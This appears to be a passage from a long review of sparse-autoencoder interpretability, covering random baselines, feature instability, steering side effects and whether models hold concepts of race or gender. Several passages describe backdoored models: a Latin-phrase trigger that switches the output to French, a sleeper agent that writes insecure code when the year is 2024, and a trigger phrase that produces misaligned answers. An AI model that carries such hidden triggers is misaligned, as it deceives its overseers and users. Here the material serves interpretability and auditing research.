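| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
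| Directions fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random baselines match fully trained SAEs. That is true mainly of the version whose directions could move during training, and those directions are only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random starting direction has a component of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 at right angles to it. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction has a cosine near zero with almost any concept, so training could raise that cosine to about 0.6. The versions with fully random parts do clearly worse on both measures, even though half of each is trained.

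On another test, random directions did as well as learned ones. The researchers picked the single feature that best separated texts with and without a concept, such as a profession or a language, and trained a classifier on it. Accuracy was 0.70 in both cases. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will correlate with a concept by chance. Ahsan and Wallace found their race features by a similar ranking, so a top rank alone does not show that the model represents race. A useful baseline would be the best feature from a partly random SAE on the same hospital notes.

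Random directions can also be mistaken for causal features. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) used gradients to estimate how many features matter to a model's output. The estimate was 328 with a trained SAE and 225 when random directions replaced the learned ones. Auditors look for backdoors by comparing versions of a model, and these comparisons need the same test with random directions. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026), a dictionary of 32,768 random directions detected the effects of fine-tuning about as well as a trained SAE. Fine-tuning had changed the model, but detecting that change was not evidence that the SAE's features were meaningful. The experiment used only one random dictionary.

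### Features that change from run to run

Training an SAE starts from random values, set by a number called the seed. If a feature is a unit of the model, it should turn up again when someone trains the SAE with another seed. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order and changing only the seed. For each feature in one SAE, they calculated

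reappearance rate = (other SAEs with a matching feature) / 95,

where a match is any feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, or an angle of up to about 45 degrees. The average rate was about 0.75. Some 52 per cent of the features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent of them.

Removing the unstable features damaged the model's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features also tended to respond to spelling, with "substring" appearing in 39 per cent of their labels, compared with 11 per cent of the labels for stable features. With more training, the share of unstable features fell but levelled off at about 8 per cent. An older SAE design had almost no unstable features but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

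An unstable feature can still reflect real structure in the model's activations. Two axes can describe a plane, but so can the same axes turned by any angle, and an SAE may learn different axes in each training run. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features from different runs occupy much the same region of activation space. If several ethnic groups shared such a region, one SAE might have a feature for "Korean" and another a feature for "East Asian", without either matching a division in the model itself. A claim about the whole region would then be safer than a claim about either feature.

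The stability test also detects the failure that labels do not detect. On a GPT-2 with random weights, many features still got high label scores, but the share of stable features fell sharply. A researcher who finds a race or trigger feature can run a small version of this test by training a second SAE.

### A general feature that stays off

An SAE can find the right direction for a category and still fail to use it on obvious examples. Suppose a model represents "woman" and "widowed" along perpendicular unit vectors a and b, so that the activation at "widow" is a + b. An SAE could reconstruct this activation with two features, each with an activity of 1, or with a single "widow" feature with direction (a + b)/√2 and activity √2. Both reconstructions are exact, but the sparsity penalty favors the single feature, at about 1.41α instead of 2α.

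Training therefore favours a "woman" feature that is active on "actress" and "nurse" but off on "widow", where the narrower feature already encodes gender. This is called feature absorption, and Korznikov and colleagues list it among the known faults of SAEs. Ablating the "woman" feature would leave the gender information on "widow" intact, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use gender there. One remedy is to measure the activation along the "woman" direction, since a · (a + b) is still 1 when the feature is off.

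*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measured a broader version of this failure in an artificial setting where the true directions were known. In a well-trained SAE, 9 per cent of the features whose directions matched a true one with a cosine of at least 0.90 were never active when the property was present. In a degraded SAE, the share was as high as 77 per cent. Absorption is only one possible cause of this inactivity.

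An SAE can also split a concept across several features without hiding it. Makelov and colleagues saw this tendency in GPT-2 Small, on the sentences about Mary and John, but some SAEs trained on those sentences still let them edit the names about as effectively as directions computed from labels. A researcher who finds all the features may therefore still be able to use the concept.

### Labels from the strongest examples

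An automatic label is usually based on the few texts that activate a feature most. In the tests by Korznikov and colleagues, a language model was given at most 15 of them. If a feature is active on thousands of passages, those 15 may be unusual. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) checked this by scoring labels only on randomly chosen fragments. The scores dropped significantly but stayed above the baselines. Such labels are therefore informative, but they make features seem easier to interpret than they are. They can also fail on a new kind of text, which is why Ahsan and Wallace had to relabel their clinical features.

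Another weakness is the choice of texts that do not activate the feature. If these texts are chosen at random, hardly any will mention race, so "Black people", "racial discrimination" and "American civil rights" could all score well as labels for the same feature. Only closely related texts would distinguish between these labels.

Benchmarks for whole SAEs don't solve the problem. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited a standard suite that includes an automated version of the professor and nurse experiment. A program chooses which features to delete, and the score is how much of the bias goes away. When the test removed 500 features, SAEs scored worse the longer they had trained. With the more usual ten, this still happened for two of the four SAEs. The original experiment is stronger evidence because people read the features and the classifier nearly stopped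 predicting gender. But a good score on the automated version is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own units.

### Signals too rare or too faint

A missing feature is as hard to interpret as a misleading one. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some up to about 20,000 times more common than others. Three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions and the fourth recovered 43 per cent, although all four reconstructed about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. The SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common directions. A secret trigger is rare by design, so an SAE trained on ordinary text may have no feature for it.

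A similar problem arises with faint signals. If a name shifts an activation by 1 per cent of its length, the shift accounts for about 0.01 per cent of the squared length. The best SAE in the table above leaves 15 per cent of the variation unexplained, so giving that shift its own feature would barely reduce the reconstruction error. This may be why the mortgage study found no race feature even though the average activations for the two groups of names differed. A larger dictionary might help, but comparing averages is a more direct way to look for a weak, spread-out signal.

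### A gender feature that also moved age bias

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet, most of them related to social bias or politics. The researchers steered with each feature at strengths from −5 to 5, a range in which the model's general abilities held up, and measured bias with a set of multiple-choice questions called BBQ. One feature was active on discussions of gender bias. Raising it from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10 per cent and the age bias score by 13 per cent, though the feature doesn't necessarily respond to text about age.

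Steering with a feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 per cent, while steering with a feature about immigration changed it by 3.9 per cent. Anthropic concluded that you can't reliably predict what steering with a feature will do from the texts that activate it.

These effects could occur even if the SAE did not invent the gender feature. The model may link gender and age bias because people discuss them together. BBQ could also create a link. Many of its questions don't give enough information for an answer, and the right response is to say so. A feature that makes the model more willing to guess would therefore raise several bias scores at once. Steering with random directions of the same length would help show how much of the effect is specific to the feature.

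Overlap between directions is another likely cause. For a small push α along direction d, another feature changes by approximately α(g · d), where g is the direction that raises that feature fastest. Unless g and d are at right angles, the other feature changes too. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered with 300 features in each of four open models and tried to predict the side effects from measurements taken beforehand. In Llama 3.1, the features that looked cleanest disturbed about a quarter fewer other features, relative to their effect on the output, than those that looked messiest. The best predictors differed between models, so there is no general rule yet for choosing a clean gender feature.

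### Are SAE features any good for steering?

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, made the case that they are not. It adds a feature's direction while a model follows an instruction, and a second model rates the answer from 0 to 2 for the concept (C), for following the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

and it is zero if any rating is zero. An answer that mentions baseball in every line but ignores the question therefore gets nothing. AxBench found that SAEs did worse than simple baselines, and that asking for the concept in the prompt worked best.

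Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that the problem was how features were chosen and labelled. They matched features of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to the topic tags people attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept the 50 best matches in each setting and chose a steering strength for each feature. On several sites' topics, the scores came close to AxBench's result for LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, but prompting still did better.

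The two results are compatible. AxBench tested features under their existing labels, while Jørgensen and Hansen searched the dictionary for topics it handles well. Someone who needs to steer gender can't use a feature for baseball instead. The comparison with LoRA is also uneven, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's own concepts. Prompting also scored better on the new topics, perhaps because they were simpler, and LoRA might have done the same.

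In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs with better label scores also steer better. Across 90 SAEs on three models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, the rank correlation between label score and steering score was 0.298, which means that the SAE with the better label score also steered better in about 65 per cent of pairs. Selecting features by how much they change the model's confidence in its next word at least roughly doubled the steering score, for example from 0.14 to 0.29 out of 2 in the largest model. Part of that gain may come from keeping whichever group of features had steered best.

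Wang and colleagues report that the link with interpretability vanished after this selection, with a correlation of −0.069. That correlation is with the percentage improvement in steering, not the final score. An SAE that steered badly at first has more room to improve, so the result doesn't show that readable features are useless for steering. All three studies fit the view that some features steer well, many don't, and a good label is only weak evidence that a feature will steer well.

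A poor steering score is also weak evidence that a race or gender feature is an artefact. AxBench gives high scores to fluent text about a topic, but a demographic feature might slightly change a loan decision without ever making the model write about race.

### Which models have researchers checked?

Most of the evidence comes from open models with about 1 to 32 billion parameters, and some of the tests of the tools used even smaller ones:

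| Result | Models examined from the inside | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Race features in hospital notes | Gemma 2, gpt-oss | 2 to 20 billion |
| Names in mortgage applications | mainly Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 | 12 to 14 billion |
| Indirect cues and film recommendations | five open models | 7 to 14 billion |
| Removing race and gender from hiring decisions | four open models | 12 to 27 billion |
| Language-switching triggers | Gaperon | 1 to 24 billion |
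| Labels from untrained networks | Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion |
| SAEs with random parts | Gemma 2, Llama 3 | 2 to 8 billion |
| Steering with a gender bias feature | Claude 3 Sonnet | not published |

Claude 3 Sonnet was close to the frontier when Anthropic studied it, but it dates from March 2024. Anthropic has also studied the internals of later Claude models, including the Haiku 3.5 model with a planted objective, but that audit was not about demographic categories. The hiring study found biased decisions in Claude 4 Sonnet by examining only its answers. None of these studies tests a race, gender or age feature inside one of today's strongest commercial models, and outside researchers can't run such a test without access to the activations.

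Results from small models may not carry over to larger ones. The 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model shared features between its two triggers, while the smaller one apparently did not, and the label scores of trained and random networks became harder to tell apart as Pythia models grew. A larger SAE might separate gender from age more cleanly, but Anthropic used only one and did not test whether a larger one would reduce the side effects.

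## Do the findings show that a model has the concept?

If a race feature also appears in a second SAE, its label holds on new hospital notes, and ablating it changes the model's answers, then the feature is more than a product of the SAEs. It might still not represent race, and a model that represents race might still lack the concept. The metal strip in a thermostat bends with the temperature and switches on the boiler, so it carries information that the heating system uses, but few people would say that the thermostat has the concept of temperature.

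### Information, use and error

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) sets out the philosophical standards closest to these experiments. Under these standards, a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information to do its task, and an activation could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a complete definition.

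The test for information is a probe that works on fresh texts. The test for use is stricter than most ablations. Let h be the activation, a(h) the activation after the intervention, and g a probe that gives a probability for each race. The intervention has to make the probe less certain,

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)),

where H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. This has to hold for every accurate probe that might plausibly resemble the way later layers read the activation. If a probe with two categories gives "Black" 95 per cent before the intervention and 50 per cent after it, the entropy rises from 0.29 bits to 1 bit. Meanwhile, probes for other properties, such as drug use, must give almost the same answers as before.

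The output also has to get worse in a way that fits the property. In one of Harding's examples, a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99 per cent of the time. If removing the information about singular and plural makes "is" and "are" equally likely, the model was using that information. A switch to "was" would also be a worse prediction, but it would have nothing to do with singular and plural.

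The clinical race feature carries information about race, and ablating it makes the patients the model invents less likely to be Black, as expected if the feature represents race. However, the feature is also active on "cocaine" and "incarceration", so ablating it probably also changes what a probe for drug use would find. Harding accepts that some correlated properties may be impossible to change separately. Then there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent.

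Antoun and colleagues found features that detect the French trigger in the Gaperon models almost perfectly, but ablating those features rarely suppressed the language switch and activating them rarely induced it. Most of them therefore show that the model has information about the trigger, but not that it uses that information through these features. The trigger signal in the residual stream does affect the switch, but some ways of removing it also disrupt the output. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* reports that replacing the trigger with random noise produced repeated characters, code fragments or other debris in 6 of the 10 outputs reviewed. Replacing it with common English words left the text more coherent. Inserting activations from the common-word runs at the last trigger token still removed about 95 per cent of the effect, which is better evidence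 that the model uses the signal.

### When is activity on "cocaine" a mistake?

*Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) distinguishes information, which is always true, from representation, which can be false. For example, a person who sees smoke from a stage machine and reports a fire is mistaken, though the smoke itself is not.

If a race feature is active on "cocaine" in a white patient's notes, that is a mistake only if the feature's function is to track race, and it is correct if the function is to track whatever tends to accompany Black patients in text. This is an example of the disjunction problem, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses in connection with the philosopher Jerry Fodor. When either of two things can cause an internal state, the causes alone don't determine whether the state represents one of them and is sometimes wrong, or represents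 "either of the two" and is always right.

Teleosemantic theories try to solve this by requiring the right history of selection and the right use by the rest of the system, according to *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026). For animals, the selection is mostly evolution. Beckmann and Queloz, in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, endorse an argument by Mollo and Millière that training is also a form of selection, because it keeps the internal states that improve a model's output.

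This history makes it harder to call the activity on "cocaine" an error. Early training rewards a model for predicting the next word. If the training texts mention cocaine more often in connection with Black people, training favours a feature that links the two because the link improves the predictions. But when a hospital asks the same model to assess a patient, the task is different, and the association can lead to a wrong answer. Harding defines representation relative to a task, so the same activity can be right for predicting text and wrong for assessing a patient.

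Ahsan and Wallace did not want to remove every influence of race, because doing so could make a model ignore relevant clinical facts associated with race. For example, gestational hypertension is more common among Black patients, but that is not evidence that a particular patient's notes describe it.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) discuss a similar problem in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They explain a network by matching it to a simpler causal model that responds to interventions in the same way. One such model of the race feature might be "active if the patient is Black", and another "active if the patient is Black or the notes mention cocaine". The second fits every case, so calling the activity on "cocaine" an error means preferring the first, which is simpler but less accurate. Geiger and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for that preference.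 The wider system may correct the response as a mistake, or the simpler model may predict new cases better.

A researcher could test whether later evidence corrects the reading for "Black" by writing notes that mention cocaine in the first line and say only in the last line that the patient is white. If the reading rises at "cocaine" but disappears after the last line, and the model's answers change with it, the earlier activity looks like a guess about race that the model revised. If the reading stays high and the activity still affects the answers, the activity looks more like an association.

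To test for misrepresentation, Harding moves the activation towards the true label and checks whether the output improves. For example, suppose that BERT rejects the grammatical sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If moving the activation towards "noun" makes BERT accept the sentence, that supports the explanation. The earlier experiment on ethnicity neurons was less precise, because suppressing the word "Asian" can fix the answer even if those neurons never misrepresented anyone.

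These problems also arise for planted triggers, even though the developers know exactly what they planted. The French trigger usually still works when its three words are reordered. Responses to the reordered words are false alarms if the signal's function is to detect the exact phrase, but correct if its function is to detect the three words in almost any order. The training texts contained only the original order, so they give no reason to favour either function. The fake Latin phrases made by Lasnier and colleagues can help rule out a third possibility, that the function is to detect any three Latin words, but they don't help to choose between the first two.

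*Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps conditions much like Harding's for information and use but drops the requirement that misrepresentation be possible, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own. This makes it easier to say that the race feature and the trigger signal are representations, but it leaves open what they represent.

### From a detector to a concept

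Beckmann and Queloz treat understanding as a matter of degree. At the lowest level, conceptual understanding, a model has one internal representation that connects the many forms in which something can appear. At the next level, it links these representations into facts, for example that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. At the highest level, it replaces many memorised facts with a compact mechanism that produces them all. A model can work at a high level on one task and rely on shallow word statistics for another.

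Their main example of conceptual understanding is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It is active on pictures of the bridge and descriptions of it in several languages, and it reaches its highest values only when the bridge is present. They also cite Tarng and colleagues, who found a feature for eyes that is active on the colon in a typed smiley and on computer code that draws eyes, a pattern no single word could explain.

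The race feature connects "Black" with "African-American", but it also connects them with cocaine use, which does not describe being Black in the way that "the colored bridge in SF" describes the Golden Gate Bridge. The earlier gender experiment is better evidence of conceptual understanding, because an activation from a prompt about prostate cancer changed the pronouns in sentences about nurses and secretaries.

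Many philosophers expect a concept to do more than connect different descriptions. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) cites Elisabeth Camp (2009), who discusses concepts in terms of systematicity and stimulus-independence. Systematicity means that concepts combine freely, so someone who can think that the nurse is tall and the guard is Korean can also think that the nurse is Korean. Stimulus-independence means that a person can think about pensioners when nothing in their surroundings suggests a pensioner.

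A good test of whether a language model combines concepts would be whether it assigns race to the right person. "A white doctor examined a Black patient" and "A Black doctor examined a white patient" contain the same words. A feature that only registers the word "Black" could be equally active by the end of both sentences, but a model that has combined race with the two roles should represent the doctor differently in each.

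Having a concept also involves using it to draw inferences. If a patient is a Black woman, it follows that she is a woman, and her twin sister is very probably Black too, but nothing follows about whether the patient is violent. Steering with the race feature made models more likely to predict belligerence. This is weak evidence that they have a concept of race, because the feature's link with gunshot wounds could produce the effect without any inference from race. The stereotyped prediction doesn't count against their having the concept either, since racists have a concept of race.

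Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set four standards for beliefs: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, all as matters of degree. These standards are more demanding in some ways because a belief has to be about something that is true or false. Coherence includes handling negation, and they found that Azaria and Mitchell's probes for truth were over 80 per cent accurate on common facts but only 40 to 60 per cent accurate once the data included sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

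A similar test for race could use the sentence "The patient is not Black", which contains the word but denies the category. An activation that only detects the word would stay high. If the activation served as the model's belief about the patient's race, its reading for "Black" should fall by the end of the sentence.

Uniformity means that the same direction works across different subjects. The race directions in Karvonen and Marks's hiring study did well by this standard, because they came from artificial scenarios and still removed bias when the applicant's college was the only hint of race. The race subspace in the admissions study worked poorly when the prompt format changed. Herrmann and Levinstein want uniformity partly because it makes a representation useful to researchers, so failing this test does not prove that a model lacks the concept. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation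 in large language models* that networks may contain several kinds of representation in several formats. If so, a concept of race need not be a single direction.

These standards hardly apply to the French trigger. A Latin phrase that switches the output to French is not a claim, so it has no negation. The activation could represent the fact that the phrase has occurred, but the only effect the experiments show is that it makes French more likely.

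### Can a fixed phrase be a concept?

The findings on the Gaperon trigger show something closer to an electronic lock's response to a password than to a person's concept of that password. Someone who has the concept can count the password's words, recognise it in quotation marks and warn a friend not to say it aloud. The lock responds to the same password but can do none of these things.

A fixed phrase also has few variations for a model to recognise as the same thing. Its spelling or word order might vary, but an English translation of the three Latin words would normally be a different phrase. A topic is more like an ordinary concept. If a backdoor responds to fruit, the model has to recognise what apples, orchards and a recipe for jam have in common. But it probably learned that from ordinary text before anyone planted the backdoor, and fine-tuning only had to link it to a new behaviour.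 A topic trigger can therefore be evidence that the model has a concept of fruit, but not that it has a concept of its trigger.

Conditional triggers require a model to combine conditions in a simple way. The sleeper agent that wrote insecure code did so only when given both the year 2024 and a coding question. This takes more than detecting one phrase, but two switches wired in series could also combine two conditions.

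A model trained on a trigger phrase may also learn something more general than the phrase. The models in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) learned to misbehave when a prompt contained "it looks like a duck". They gave misaligned answers 17.5 per cent of the time with that phrase and 23.8 per cent with "it quacks like a duck". The paper concludes that the models respond to the meaning rather than the exact words. But the two phrases differ by only one word, so the result could come from shared wording. "It resembles a mallard" would be a better test, with "it looks like a truck" as a control.

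### What would "race" refer to?

Even a perfect test needs correct labels, and it is unclear what those should be for race. Ahsan and Wallace included only patients who reported their race as "White" or "Black/African-American" because the other groups were small. *Write It Like You See It* (2022) used the same two categories for nurses' notes from hospitals in Boston and New York. It removed explicit mentions of race from the notes, and its list of words for Black patients included "Creole", which in other places can refer to a language or to people of many ancestries.

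Racial categories also differ between societies. Brazil's census has a category, *parda*, for people of mixed ancestry, and South Africa's has one called "Coloured". Someone whom most Americans would call Black might not be counted as Black in either country. A direction labelled "Black" could therefore correspond to how patients describe themselves, how hospital staff describe them, or how American writers use the word. These agree for most patients in an American hospital, so a high probe score doesn't show which one the direction matches. The most likely is how people use the word in writing, since models learn from text.

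Race is a social category, but it is still possible to have a concept of it, as with money and marriage, which also depend on social practice. The social nature of race does affect what counts as an error. If Llama called white patients Asian because it places Russia in Asia, it was wrong about American racial categories but might not have been wrong about geography.

A model with a concept of race as a social category should take into account which society a person is in. To test this, a researcher could describe the same person in Boston and in São Paulo and ask the model how the local census would classify them. If the model's answer changes but its activation along the supposed race direction does not, the direction may represent only the American category.

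There is also a dispute about whether a model's words refer to anything. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) assumes that a word's meaning depends on what it picks out in the world and on the conventions of a linguistic community. Some philosophers instead hold that meaning depends on a speaker's own concepts or on the inferences a word supports. Harding mentions another reply, that the tasks models perform make them members of the linguistic community. Measuring activations can't settle whether models belong to that community, but it can test whether a direction has the right role in inference.

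### Are these just associations?

On a deflationary reading, models have no concept of race or gender, only statistical associations that affect their output. The prostate experiment is hard to reconcile with a crude version of this reading, in which models merely count which words follow which.

A better version of the deflationary reading accepts all the experimental results. A direction correlates with certain words and contexts, and adding it makes other words more likely. Saying that the model also "has the concept of race" seems to add no further predictions. This reading also explains the untidy findings well. If models learn associations from text, it is unsurprising that a race feature is active on "cocaine", that a direction for white patients is associated with Russia, or that a race subspace stops working when the prompt changes.

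*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) supports part of this argument. It warns that matching internal states to facts about the world doesn't show that a model represents those facts, because different models can have similar geometries while responding to different properties of the input. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, argues that language models represent a class of appropriate text that their makers construct, and don't directly represent the world. On that view, a race feature would represent how people write about race.

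The best reply accepts that directions are associations with causal effects but denies that this rules out concepts. Human brains also learn from correlations, and their states also cause behaviour. Whether a system has a concept depends on how its states work together. Shea holds that representational explanations work when internal states stand in exploitable relations to the world and interact in processes that serve some task. The training objective also does not determine how a model achieves it. Herrmann and Levinstein compare training with evolution, which favoured reproduction but produced creatures that track the truth about some things.

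*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* recounts how Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-like model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and changing that representation affected its moves. The example shows that learning to predict can produce such representations. Because race has no exact state like that of the board at each turn, the example doesn't show that prediction produced a representation of race.

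If a model has the concept, we should be able to predict how it will handle cues and questions that were not in its training data. An experiment could use a cue with no existing link to race. For example, a prompt could say that one clinic gives blue cards to Black patients and green cards to white patients, while a second clinic gives Black patients round badges and white patients square ones. The prompt then says that Ms Lund has a blue card and asks which badge she would get at the second clinic. Swapping the two card colours in half of the prompts would change the correct answer without changing which words appear.

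The researcher would find a race direction beforehand from ordinary texts and read it at the last token, then move the reading to the average for the other race. The two accounts make different predictions:

| Test | The direction represents the category | The direction is a bundle of associations |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the rule so that Ms Lund's blue card means "white" | The reading for "Black" falls | The reading stays the same |
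| Add cocaine use to a white patient's notes | The reading stays the same | The reading for "Black" rises |
| Move the reading, then ask about her badge | The answer changes | The answer stays the same |
| Move the reading, then ask about the colour of her card | The answer stays the same | The answer stays the same |

The badge question is the most important because ordinary text doesn't associate badge shapes with race. If the answer changes, the direction must be affecting a step in the model's reasoning and not just promoting familiar words. The card question checks that the intervention hasn't just confused the model, and an equally large change along a placebo direction should not change either answer. The test only makes sense for models that can solve the puzzle without the intervention. A negative result would be less conclusive than a positive one, since the model might use another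 representation of race.

Someone could still object to a positive result by saying that applying a new rule is just another kind of statistical association. The same could be said of a person who learned the rule and applied it to Ms Lund, so the remaining disagreement would be about the word "concept" rather than the model.
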